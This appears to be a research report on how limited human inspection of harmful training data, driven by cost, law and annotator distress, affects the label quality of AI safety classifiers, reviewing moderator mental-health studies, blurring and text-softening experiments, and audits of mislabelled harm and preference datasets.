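# How limited human inspection of harmful training data affects the quality of safety classifiers

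## What safety classifiers learn from, and why much of it goes unread

A safety classifier, also called a guard model, decides whether a text, an image or a conversation is harmful under a stated policy. Chatbot developers use these classifiers to stop dangerous requests and replies, social media companies use them to find posts that break the rules, and people who assemble training data for language models use them to remove harmful pages. A classifier learns from examples that already have a label, such as "harmful" or "safe", and the harmful examples include threats, hate speech and descriptions of violence. Reading this material can hurt people, so teams limit who reads it and how much, and any wrong labels may go unnoticed.

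### Where the classifier sits

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each user request before it reaches a chatbot. The classifier labels the request safe or unsafe and identifies the part of the policy that an unsafe request would break. The application then lets the request through, blocks it, logs it, or sends it to a larger model or a human reviewer. Blatantly harmful requests are easy to classify, but harmless requests that use violent words are harder. For example, a classifier that has learned to react to the word "kill" rather than to the user's intent will flag a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

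Other classifiers check what the chatbot writes. Anthropic's first system had one classifier for the input and one for the output. The output classifier scored the reply piece by piece as it appeared and halted it once the score crossed a threshold, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips for language models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the replacement, in which a probe of the model's internal activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that sees both sides of the conversation. The probe uses very little compute. The system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month on live traffic. OpenAI has a similar arrangement against biological misuse, with a fast topic classifier followed by a reasoning model.

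Social media classifiers judge posts and advertisements. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Financial Times story that AI tools handled half of Meta's content review in June 2026 and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) says the target covers only specific content formats. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that by November, Meta employees were complaining that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Meta replied that its newest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans, a figure that depends on a set of verdicts assumed to be correct.

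Classifiers also filter the text that language models learn from. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to screen a million random web pages, and the model flagged about 50,000 as possibly harmful. Two in-house experts labelled a test set of 491 pages, about one for every two thousand in the original sample.

### Terms

The table uses a gardening forum whose only rule forbids insulting other members.

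| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | The verdict attached to a training or test item | "Harmful", on the comment "You are an idiot, roses need sun." |
| Label error | A label that is wrong under the dataset's own written policy | "Safe", on that same comment. |
| Label noise | The label errors of a dataset taken together, described by how often each class is mistaken for the other | The labels miss 10 of 50 insults (20%) and call 19 of 950 polite comments insults (2%). |
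| Annotator disagreement | Different verdicts from careful people on the same item, which need not mean that any of them erred | One reader finds "Well, you tried" kind and another finds it mocking. |
| Gold labels | Labels made with extra care, against which other labels are checked | Three moderators read each of 200 comments and talk through every split. |
| Audit | A planned check of labels by people, to measure the error rate or correct errors | A moderator draws 100 labelled comments at random and rereads them against the rule. |
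| Exposure | The amount of harmful material a person reads or views, in items or hours | Five of those 100 comments are insults, so the moderator's exposure is five items. |
| Pre-screening | Having a model label, filter or rank items before any person sees them | A model goes through 1,000 comments and passes on the 80 that look rude. |
| Base rate | The share of items that are truly harmful | Fifty insults in 1,000 comments make a base rate of 5%. |
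| Precision and recall | The share of flagged items that are truly harmful, and the share of truly harmful items that are flagged | A classifier flags 60 comments and 40 of the 50 insults are among them, so precision is 67% and recall 80%. |
| Stratum | A group of items sampled separately in an audit | The moderator draws 50 comments from the 920 that the model held back. |
| Anchoring | The pull of a suggested label on the person asked to check it | A moderator who sees "insult" already filled in is likelier to agree. |

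Label error and annotator disagreement are hard to tell apart in data. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), 27.5% of the prompts that were annotated a second time received a different safe-or-harmful verdict. Kappa, an agreement statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55. The researchers deliberately picked borderline prompts that a strong guard model got wrong, so 27.5% is not an estimate for ordinary data. It is also not an error rate, because when the policy does not settle a prompt, two annotators can disagree without either making a mistake.

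### The path of one item

Suppose the item is a request for help reading a roommate's private messages. The path it might take is unusually well documented for one dataset, built for the open moderation tool in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024).

The first step is collecting requests. A language model may have written a request, in a pipeline that generates prompts across 13 kinds of harm. The request may also come from logs of real chatbot conversations, or from an older dataset whose annotators typed it by hand. We can be certain that someone working on a dataset has read the request only if an annotator typed it.

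The policy determines what counts as harmful. WildGuard groups 13 kinds of harm under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. People write the policy, but that work involves reading rules rather than individual training examples.

Each item then needs a label, and usually nobody reads the item to assign one. Rao and colleagues had several language models produce both a refusal and a compliant answer to each synthetic request. GPT-4 then labelled whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal, and the team re-sorted items whose labels did not match the intended ones. An automatic moderation service supplied the harm labels for requests from chat logs.

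Human annotators audited 500 sampled items. Their majority verdict matched GPT-4's on whether the request was harmful for 92% of items, whether the answer was harmful for 82%, and whether the answer was a refusal for 95%. WildGuard's finished training set has 86,759 items, so the audit can have covered at most about one in 170 of them. It is also unclear how to interpret the 18% of answers on which the annotators and GPT-4 differed, because annotators who judged the harmfulness of answers for WildGuard's test set agreed with each other at only 0.50 on the kappa scale. Some of the differences must come from GPT-4's errors, some from the annotators' errors, and some from neither.

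Aggregation combines several verdicts into one label, so a training item with a single machine verdict skips this step. Test items got much more attention. Three annotators judged each of 1,725 request-and-answer pairs, and the majority verdict became the gold label. The team dropped any item on which no two annotators agreed. Finally, they ran GPT-4 over the test set and reread the items where it contradicted the gold label, a check that would have missed any error GPT-4 shared with the annotators.

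Nobody has to read the data to train or test a classifier. In training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier until it reproduces the labels. In testing, a program compares the classifier's outputs with the gold labels and computes a score. A person sees an item again only if someone looks into the failures. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) did this by checking its classifier's errors against its own written policy, then removing benchmark mislabels and policy disagreements before treating the rest as genuine errors.

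Other teams may then reuse the item. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, trained a small classifier on WildGuard's training set and used GPT-4.1 to add labels for the type of harm. They caution that the added labels are weak supervision because a model generated them. WildGuard reports that a model also generated many of the harm labels they inherited. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, merged more than 55 public datasets into one of about 208,000 items. They mapped the old labels onto their own scheme, then used one model to write an explanation for each label and another to discard items whose label and explanation didn't match. Humans did spot checks at the end. The automatic check would miss a wrong label if a fluent explanation supported it.

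This kind of reuse has become normal. *SafetyPrompts*, a review of 144 open safety datasets by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, found that 34 of the 59 published in 2024 took some or all of their items from older datasets, up from 10 of 43 the year before. About a fifth of the datasets released since 2023 consist entirely of text written by language models. Around half of all 144 datasets are hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them, but these tend to be small, often under a thousand items, and most are for evaluating chatbots rather than training classifiers.

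### Who reads, and why so little

Paid annotators do most of the reading that does happen. For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), a data company supplied a stable team of 20 to 30 people. They had to pass an exam before starting, and their work was randomly checked every day. Annotators for *ModelCitizens* (2025) earned at least $16 an hour and received content warnings and a guide to mental health resources.

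Researchers who build a dataset sometimes inspect the data themselves instead of recruiting outside annotators, as they did for *SentGuard* (2026). *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (2025) reports that its researchers labelled every image in-house to spare third parties, with limits on exposure time, and acknowledges that this could bias the labels. It also meant that the researchers were exposed to the images instead.

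Outside auditors, who had no part in building the dataset, are often developers of another classifier who check a public test set because their own model did badly on some of its items. This motivates them to look closely, but it also gives them an incentive to conclude that the test set was wrong.

All three groups read little of the data, partly because reading it is expensive. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes hand labelling as slow and resource-intensive. Reading the 1,259,451 records behind HaloGuard 1.0 once, at an assumed thirty seconds each, would take about 10,500 hours and cost about $168,000 at $16 an hour. Three readers per record would triple that. Most research groups could not afford this, although a large company could. Datasets also now grow faster than any team can read them. *DT-Guard* (2026) started from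 1,918,565 raw samples and used a language model as its annotator, with experts verifying labels later in the process.

The law can also prevent staff from inspecting training data. In many countries, possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime, and a research purpose is often not a legal defense, so staff may be legally barred from viewing the images their classifier is supposed to detect.

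Harmful data may also go unread because reading it can be distressing. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (2022) lists people who collect, annotate or audit data among those whom harmful text can hurt. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, explicitly gives reducing human annotation of harmful content as a motive. Some teams limit exposure instead. The annotators of toxic memes for *STEMTOX* (2025) received only 50 a day. Other teams may not limit exposure, or may do so without reporting it. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found only nine papers that discussed the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers.

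This report focuses on distress as a reason for leaving data unread. Legal prohibition is the extreme case, where the permitted exposure is zero. In practice the reasons are hard to separate. For *TWGuard* (2026), a guard model for Taiwan, automatic pre-screening cut 21,012 prompts to 930 before annotators saw any. This both saved money and reduced the annotators' exposure, and we can't tell from the numbers which of the two the team cared about.

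### Four claims to test

The worry about limited reading is a chain of four claims. If one of them fails, the conclusion does not follow.

1. Protecting people reduces how much they read. Daily caps and in-house labelling suggest that it does. But cost and scale would leave most items unread anyway. About 65% of HaloGuard 1.0's records are harmless, and its builders relied on automated checks for those too. What matters is how much reading protection removes beyond what the budget had already removed.

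2. Less reading leaves errors in place. The builders of *Protect* (2025) found that the labels in many public safety datasets rested on keywords and lost the context. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which covers benchmarks well beyond safety, traced mistakes that later benchmarks had copied unchanged from their sources. The claim would fail if models could find such errors as well as people can, or if people who did read the items mostly disagreed with one another.

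3. Errors in the labels degrade the classifier. This is less obvious than it sounds, because noise can average out over many training examples, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* allows for data on people's preferences. Errors that all lean one way are more worrying. In one experiment the HaloGuard 2.0 team relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The classifier raised half as many false alarms, but its recall fell by 17 percentage points. The relabelling was deliberate, so this is only indirect evidence about mistakes.

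4. A test set with the same errors hides the damage. If a keyword rule has marked "How do I kill a frozen program?" as harmful in both the training set and the test set, a classifier that flags the question earns a point for it. Test errors can also work the other way. When the HaloGuard 1.0 team went through their classifier's failures, they concluded that most of the harms it had apparently missed were mislabelled test items, which means the benchmarks had made it look worse than it was. For errors to hide damage, the training and test labels have to be wrong in the same direction, and that is likeliest when both come from the same model, the same rule or the same older dataset.

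## Protecting the people who read harmful material

Most of the evidence on how harmful material affects its readers comes from social media moderators, not people who label training data, though the two groups overlap considerably. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who do this kind of work for technology companies and their contractors, and 24 of the 36 who labelled data also moderated content. Full-time moderators probably read more material, and faster, than the annotators of a typical research dataset, so their distress scores may overstate the harm to annotators. But even fairly benign material can cause distress. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, mention a project in which people who labelled news articles reported nightmares.

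### How much harm reading does

Early research on content moderators' mental health relied largely on comparisons with other jobs. According to Zhang and colleagues, a review by Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021), *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*, likened moderators to journalists, emergency dispatchers and sex-trafficking detectives, who witness traumatic scenes and can develop post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Direct measurements are more recent, and *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few studies and little agreement about what they should measure.

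*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports one of the more reliable surveys. It covered 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. The high response rate limits self-selection, since distressed people may be more willing than others to answer a survey about distress. The moderators completed the CORE-10, which has ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma and daily functioning, each scored from 0 to 4. About 24% had moderate to severe distress, and a third scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. An earlier online survey with no known response rate found higher shares, 35% and 48%. Self-selection might explain the gap, but the earlier respondents had also been in the job longer, for more than four years on average compared with less than two in the 2025 study.

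In the same survey, moderators who saw distressing content every day reported more distress than those who saw it less often. They scored 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it more rarely, so weekly or monthly exposure was barely worse than rare exposure. Scores for secondary trauma, which people develop from other people's suffering, followed the same pattern. These results don't establish that daily exposure causes the harm, because the survey asked how often people saw content that they found distressing, and someone who is already struggling may find more of it distressing. Of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support, half said their wellbeing had improved.

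Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, gave the CORE-10 to 134 moderators across Africa and found much more distress than among moderators in other regions. Distress was severe or moderate-to-severe for 55% of the African moderators. That share was 78% among those who had moderated for Meta and 47% among those who had moderated for TikTok. Former moderators were more distressed than current ones, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of lasting harm.

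The data only weakly support that reading. All 49 Meta respondents were former moderators, because the team chose not to recruit current Meta moderators, whose employers might be watching them closely. The difference between former and current moderators could therefore partly be a difference between Meta and TikTok. People may also have left because they were distressed. The team recruited through flyers in online groups of moderators, so the 55% could be too high, for the same reason as in the earlier online survey.

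Working conditions also contribute to the distress. The 15 moderators the team interviewed described expired work permits, poor pay and toxic workplaces. Moderators in the region work eight to ten hours a day and sometimes watch videos at double speed to get through them all. In December 2024 The Guardian reported that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD. That is a count rather than a rate, so we can't compare it with the survey figures.

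The best-known case of people reading harmful text for an AI developer involved Sama, an outsourcing company that had moderated Facebook content since 2019. OpenAI later sent Sama written descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, which Kenyan workers labelled for ChatGPT's safety screening. This labelling is much closer to the work behind a safety classifier than removing Facebook posts is. But Abdelkadir and colleagues recruited people who had moderated for Meta or TikTok, so we can't infer from their scores how the OpenAI labellers fared.

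*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teamers, who try to provoke an AI model into harmful output, may face their own risks because they have to play a malicious person rather than just read what one wrote. It cites interviews in which red-teamers reported guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, and an experiment in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew the learner wasn't real, and they showed weaker but still measurable signs when the learner existed only as text. However, when Anthropic surveyed its red-teamers, they mostly felt positive about their tasks. The paper's argument is plausible, but no study in this literature compares red-teamers with annotators who read the same material.

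Surveys cannot establish that reading harmful material causes distress, because they have no comparison with the same people before they started. Experiments can, at least for short-term effects. In *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 80 Korean speakers judged 100 news comments, half of them hateful. Among participants who saw the comments unaltered, the balance of positive over negative feelings, on a scale from −24 to 24, fell from 12 to about 2 in roughly 18 minutes. No group read only harmless comments, so boredom may account for some of the fall. Evidence on the effects of months of such work still comes mostly from surveys.

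### Warnings and consent

Annotators can only consent to a risk they know about. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, interviewed 23 people who design labelling tasks for crowdworkers and found no shared standard for what to disclose. The designers relied on their own sense of what would upset people, and often learned only afterwards, from indirect signals, that a task had done so. The crowdwork platform Prolific asks task designers whether a task contains disturbing content, while Amazon's Mechanical Turk gives them fewer options.

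Many of the designers saw disclosure as a trade-off with data quality. The worry is reasonable, because a clear warning changes who does the labelling. People who decline may include members of the groups that the material attacks, who may also be the best at recognising coded insults. One participant in the *HateBuffer* experiment said that hateful comments about her own gender would hurt her more if she could see the target. If people like her decline, the remaining annotators may agree with one another more but miss more harmful material. A warning could also make annotators quicker to call a borderline item harmful, because they expect to see harmful material.

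The chance that some annotators will decline is not a good reason to withhold the warning. Someone who accepts a task called "emotion detection" and finds messages to a suicide hotline may well quit halfway, so the team loses the annotator anyway. It makes more sense to warn people, record how many decline, and check whether those who remain include the people whose judgment the policy depends on.

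The same selection affects research on protections. Das and colleagues recruited only Mechanical Turk workers who held a qualification for adult content. These workers had, in effect, already agreed to see such material, and people who would have refused might have reacted more strongly.

### The right to skip

Abdelkadir and colleagues report that African moderators cannot skip items, even very graphic ones. A skip button is easy to add and lets readers avoid the items they find hardest. But this means the gaps it leaves in the data are not random.

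If readers skip 50 of 1,000 items and the team drops them, the remaining 950 contain too little of the most extreme material. This may not matter much for training, since blatant harm is easy for a classifier to detect, but it matters more for an audit. If a model labelled the skipped items correctly because they were so blatant, the audit will overestimate the model's error rate. And if readers skip a whole topic, such as self-harm, the audit won't measure errors on that topic.

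However, people also skip material when there is no skip button. Some participants in the *HateBuffer* experiment saw softened versions of the comments and could click to reveal the original wording. One of them did so only twice, and said he often passed over offensive comments without looking at the original. He still had to choose "delete" or "keep" for each one. A skip button would have let him leave a blank, whereas a forced guess enters the dataset and can't be distinguished from a careful judgment. This may be the strongest data-quality argument for a skip button.

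### Caps on reading

A cap limits how much each person reads, so it leaves items unread only when the team can't add people or time. The annotators of the *STEMTOX* memes received 50 items a day. At that rate, an audit of 500 items takes one person ten working days or ten people one day. A weekly cap of 200 texts is a little stricter than 50 a day over a five-day week, while a cap of three hours a day is much looser, since it allows 360 items at thirty seconds each.

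Adding people spreads the exposure out. Whether this reduces the total harm depends on how harm changes with exposure. If Spence and DeMarco's pattern is causal, five people who each read one day a week would suffer less harm than one person who reads every day, because weekly exposure was hardly worse than rare exposure. That would favour caps on days per week over caps on items per day. However, the team would have to train five people instead of one, and they may interpret the policy in slightly different ways.

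Some teams cap the share of harmful items instead of the number of items. Researchers who studied how raters' identities affect their toxicity labels limited likely toxic comments to 30% of the sample. This protects raters without reducing how many comments they read, but it can make the sample less toxic than the pool it came from. Suppose 60% of the comments in a pool are likely toxic, and 10% of those are mislabeled, compared with 2% of the rest. The error rate for the whole pool is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%. In a sample capped at 30%, it is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%, which understates the pool's error rate by about a third.

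If the team knows the original 60/40 split, it can correct for this by weighting the two groups back to their true shares. The corrected figure will be less precise, because raters read half as many of the likely toxic comments, where most of the errors are. Weighting can't help if the team meets the 30% limit by removing the comments that a model scored as most toxic, because nobody reads any comments of that kind and their error rate stays unknown.

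### Counselling, group sessions and breaks

Counselling does not remove items from the data or change how they look. The evidence that it helps is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than non-users, but did not differ significantly in general distress or wellbeing. About 61% said the service made them feel valued or heard, 40% said it had improved their mental health, and 9% said they took fewer sick days. Comparing users with non-users may hide a benefit, because people who feel worse have more reason to seek help.

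Trust in the service seems to matter. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed, though distress might also make people more suspicious. The African moderators judged their employers' wellness programmes inadequate. A project can make a counsellor available without having dealt with the harm.

Group debriefs affect the labels more. Abdelkadir and colleagues cite research that found peer support, along with autonomy, financial security and respect, to be fundamental to how well moderators cope. One of the team, Kauna Malgwi, has proposed group sessions that moderators lead themselves. But if annotators discuss specific items before they finish labelling, their verdicts are no longer independent. Agreement will rise even if accuracy doesn't, so three matching labels will be weaker evidence than they appear. Holding the session after labelling is finished,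 or limiting it to how people feel rather than what they decided, avoids the problem.

Showing moderators pleasant material has had inconsistent results. In *Awe versus aww*, more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented posts and saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks, but the pictures had little effect. People who had been moderators longer had a more negative experience, which seems to have outweighed any benefit. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* studied video moderation and found that mixing in positive clips significantly reduced negative emotions.

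### Blurring and greyscale

Blurring an image hides upsetting detail, but it can also hide evidence the reviewer needs. Das and colleagues measured both effects. Mechanical Turk workers each sorted nine images as sexual, graphic, safe or other. Some saw the images unblurred and some saw them with a fixed blur. Others started with a strong blur that they could reduce with a slider, permanently remove from a region by clicking, or briefly lift by hovering.

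| Version shown | Accuracy compared with no blur | Share who expected such work to drain them emotionally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No blur | – | 40% |
| Fixed medium blur | −11.5 points | 30% |
| Fixed strong blur | −26.9 points | 19% |
| Slider | −4.5 points | 36% |
| Click to reveal | −1.6 points | 51% |
| Hover to reveal | +0.4 points | 18% |

None of the three adjustable versions differed significantly from no blur in accuracy, and completion times were similar across all versions. The hover version significantly reduced emotional exhaustion, and the slider significantly increased positive feelings. Clicking was tiresome. The researchers recommend the hover version, and it looks like the best of the six for a labelling team. But participants answered the exhaustion questions by imagining the task as their job, after doing it for only about 14 minutes. The adjustable versions also made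 no difference to negative feelings at the time.

In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) tested greyscale and blurred images with Google's own moderators on live review queues. Moderators saw normal images for two weeks, then either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for two more. Greyscale increased positive feelings, while blurring decreased them and frustrated moderators. Neither changed negative feelings. According to Das and colleagues' summary of the results, moderators still flagged the most violent images effectively in greyscale. Everyone saw the normal images first and knew that something had changed, so some of the improvement could have come from expecting greyscale to help.

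*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from greyscaling or blurring images. In the first experiment, 309 people viewed normal, greyscale or blurred images, assigned at random. Mood and anxiety got worse by about the same amount in all three groups, and the number of intrusive memories in the minutes afterwards did not differ significantly. In a second experiment, 365 people chose their own format. About 70% chose normal images, and half of those said they wanted to be accurate. Two thirds of the people who chose greyscale believed it had softened the impact, but people who chose an altered format did no better on any measure. They rated their intrusive memories as more distressing, probably because more sensitive people had chosen the altered images.

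Accuracy was almost identical across formats in both experiments, at 13.4 to 13.7 out of 14 images. This is little evidence that accuracy would hold up on difficult images, because the team had excluded anyone who got more than three of the clear violations wrong, replaced or readjusted images that people couldn't identify through the blur, and scored only images on which at least 90% of earlier participants had agreed. Ordinary datasets contain many images that would have failed those checks.

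Control over the blur may explain why Das and colleagues found a benefit and Lewitzka and colleagues did not. The hover and slider versions let people decide image by image, whereas participants in Lewitzka and colleagues' 2026 study had one format for the whole task. Another possible explanation is that blurring only helps when it hides what the picture shows. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), a full blur reduced ratings of distress by 32%, but only 6.5% of viewers could tell what the image was about. Lewitzka and colleagues used a lighter blur that left images recognisable, and their participants reported working hard to imagine the missing details. If this second explanation is right, a fixed blur is poorly suited to labelling, because a blur strong enough to reduce distress leaves people close to guessing the label. With hovering, they can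 stop looking as soon as the answer is clear.

### Hidden and softened words

Text is harder to blur than images, since the harm is in the meaning. Park and colleagues tried two substitutes for blurring. One hid the target of a comment behind a grey bar, and the other used a language model to rewrite offensive phrases more mildly. A last group of participants got both and could click to see the original.

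| Version shown | Accuracy | Recall | Minutes for 100 comments | Average severity rating of the hateful comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 79% | 62% | 18 | 3.94 |
| Target hidden | 75% | 54% | 18 | 3.56 |
| Wording softened | 80% | 67% | 26 | 3.66 |
| Both, original on click | 79% | 71% | 25 | 3.58 |

Participants thought the altered comments were less hateful, and 75% of those who rated the softened wording agreed that it protected them. But their mood and fatigue were no better than those of the group that saw everything. One likely reason is that softened comments took 44% longer to judge, because people had to work out what the original had said. Softening therefore increased exposure as measured in hours.

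The differences in accuracy and recall were not statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of several percentage points. Each group had about 20 people, and recall within the unaltered group ranged from 5% to 98%.

In interviews, some participants looked back over their decisions and wanted to delete comments they had kept, often because the alteration had hidden a slur that was the only offensive part of the comment. Mistakes of this kind would all label harmful comments as safe, so they would not average out over a large dataset. A dataset that records severity would have a second problem, because people who read altered text gave lower ratings.

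But softening may also have an advantage. People who saw the raw wording often judged a comment by whether it contained an insult, while people who saw the softened wording paid more attention to the comment's overall meaning. Labels that depend on keywords are a known weakness of public safety datasets, as *Protect* found, and annotators can't rely on keywords they don't see. A sensible compromise is to show the softened text first and let annotators click to see the original. Annotators who worked this way had the highest recall in the experiment, although this could be chance.

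### Researchers who leave their own data unread

Researchers can protect themselves by reading little of their data, by paying others to read it, or by letting a language model do the labelling. It is hard to find out how common these practices are because papers rarely state how many items their authors read, although *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* mentions limits on its authors' exposure time. The HarmCheck documentation standard is one attempt to get researchers to record such choices.

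The researchers who wrote the policy are the people most likely to notice that a rule doesn't fit the data, but only if they read some of it. Suppose a policy counts every description of a weapon as harmful, and the data turns out to be full of museum catalogues. A hired annotator who follows the rule will label the catalogues "harmful", and counting label errors won't reveal the problem because those labels are correct under the policy. Someone with the authority to change the rule has to read enough items to see that it is a bad one. Fifty items might be enough, and most of them could be harmless.

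### Whether tired or hardened readers label differently

Long exposure may make people worse at labelling, in which case caps and breaks would improve the data as well as protect the people. In the *HateBuffer* experiment, fatigue rose significantly in every group within about half an hour. Spence and DeMarco cite earlier research in which moderators described feeling cynical, detached and desensitised. Someone who has read a thousand threats may no longer react to a mild one and so label it safe.

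Exposure can also change what people believe. A participant who had read unaltered comments attacking some baseball players began to wonder whether the players had done something wrong. An annotator with similar doubts might start to treat an attack as fair criticism.

Exposure could also make readers more sensitive to harmful material. In *Awe versus aww*, the moderators with the most experience reacted most negatively, which suggests they had not grown numb. More sensitive readers might label too many borderline items harmful, while tiredness might only add random mistakes in both directions.

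The experiments on blurring and softened words report accuracy averaged over a whole session, so they can't show whether annotators' judgments drift during it. A labelling team could check this with little extra work by placing the same few dozen borderline items early in the shifts of some annotators, chosen at random, and late in the shifts of the others, then comparing how often each group calls them harmful. Mildly offensive items would work best because drift would appear there first and they add little to anyone's exposure.

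## Label errors found when harm datasets are re-examined

Since 2024, several teams have re-judged items from finished harm datasets, and their headline figures for wrong labels run from about 14% to more than 80%. Most of that spread comes from how the teams chose items and what they counted as wrong. Few teams used the policy that the original annotators had followed, so the figures can include labels that were correct under that policy.

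### When "safer" becomes "safe"

The highest error rates come from preference datasets, in which an annotator picks one of two replies to the same request. Developers use these choices to train chatbots. The "chosen" and "rejected" replies are often not examples of safe and harmful text, even though they look like it.

For the harmless portion of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies and then marked which of two replies was worse. Anthropic deliberately gave them no definition of harm. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues hand-annotated a random sample of 4,200 of the 42,000 chosen conversations. In 11.8%, the model refused or explained why the request was harmful, as the dataset's name would lead a user to expect. In 44.5%, the model failed to give a sensible reply, for instance by repeating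 the question or printing a row of symbols. The remaining 43.7% contained a harmful reply that the crowdworker had picked because the other one was worse.

With a random sample of this size, the 43.7% figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. It is not an error rate, because Anthropic asked crowdworkers which reply was worse, and nothing in the audit suggests that they answered that question badly. The audit's categories also fit some conversations poorly. For example, one crowdworker asked whether time flows only forward, and a sensible answer to that is neither a refusal nor a failure.

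Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found the same confusion in PKU-SafeRLHF, another preference dataset. They had GPT-4o-mini judge both replies in 43,452 pairs, and it classified 82.2% of the chosen replies as unsafe. Here too, "chosen" meant only the safer of the two replies. A developer who reads it as "safe" would mislabel about four in five of the chosen replies. Developers can avoid this mistake by using the dataset's separate safety label for each reply, which comes with three levels of severity (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026, *CourtGuard*).

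Kumar and colleagues examined 49,388 single-exchange pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, and GPT-4o-mini classified 87.2% of the rejected replies as safe. About 73% of the full dataset is its helpful portion, where people asked about things like cooking and "rejected" means less useful. A classifier trained on these replies as examples of harm would learn to flag harmless text, such as a mediocre recipe. In one pair that did involve a risk, someone asked for a senator's home address, and the rejected reply was the refusal.

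Nobody read the 92,840 pairs, so these figures depend entirely on GPT-4o-mini's judgments. It agreed with human annotators on 93.0% of 200 replies, but those replies came from the models the team was testing, not the two datasets. An error rate of 7%, or even 20%, could not account for a figure as high as 82.2%. But GPT-4o-mini also labeled 6.6% of the chosen replies in the Helpful and Harmless pairs unsafe, and its mistakes could account for all of those.

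The hand annotation suggests that 6.6% is too low. If 43.7% of the chosen replies in the harmless portion are harmful, and that portion makes up 27% of the dataset, then at least 12% of all chosen replies are harmful. The two teams used different subsets, so the figures needn't match exactly, but either the model missed harmful replies or the human annotators were stricter. One of Kumar and colleagues' examples shows how such judgements could differ. A user asks how to hide a licence plate to take free gas, and the chosen reply is a muddled remark about putting the plate in the trunk. Kumar and colleagues regard this as active help with a crime, but Chehbouni and colleagues might well have classed it as a failure.

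### Prompts that classifiers found hard

When the WildGuard team checked its own dataset, WildGuardMix, people agreed with GPT-4's labels on 92% of the requests. *Paved with True Intents* reports only a 72.5% match for requests from the same dataset.

The two teams differed mainly in how they picked their items. For the second check, the researchers trained three small classifiers on a tenth of WildGuardMix's English training data and applied them to the rest. They kept only prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students then annotated 1,275 of these prompts without seeing the original labels, so those labels can't have biased them towards agreement.

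The other 27.5% of prompts divide into 15.2% that were relabeled from safe to harmful and 12.3% that were relabeled from harmful to safe. The paper's wording presents the 15.2% as a share of the prompts originally marked safe, but it must be a share of all the prompts, because 72.5, 15.2 and 12.3 add up to 100. If half of the prompts were originally marked safe, then 15.2% of all prompts would be about 30% of the safe ones, twice the share that the paper's wording implies.

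These changes can't all be corrections, because the students also disagreed with one another. Their kappa of 0.55 corresponds to different verdicts on roughly 22% of prompts if the two possible verdicts are about equally common. A student therefore disagreed with the original label only slightly more often than with another student. Some of the new labels were probably better, since a classifier trained on them did slightly better on held-out data than one trained on the old labels for the same prompts. Changing more than a quarter of the labels raised F1, a score that combines precision and recall, from 0.800 to 0.811.

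The students could also flag a prompt for removal if it was nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous, or if they did not wish to label it. The team dropped 222 of 1,946 annotations, mostly because of these flags. Because the same flag covered all of these reasons, we can't tell how many prompts were removed because they upset a student.

### Items where a classifier contradicts the label

Reviewers can find errors with less reading by running a good classifier over a dataset and checking only the items where its prediction differs from the label. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the classifier is right on 90% of both the correctly labeled and the mislabeled items. Its predictions will differ from 45 of the 50 wrong labels and 95 of the 950 correct ones. A reviewer will therefore find 45 errors by reading 140 items instead of all 1,000.

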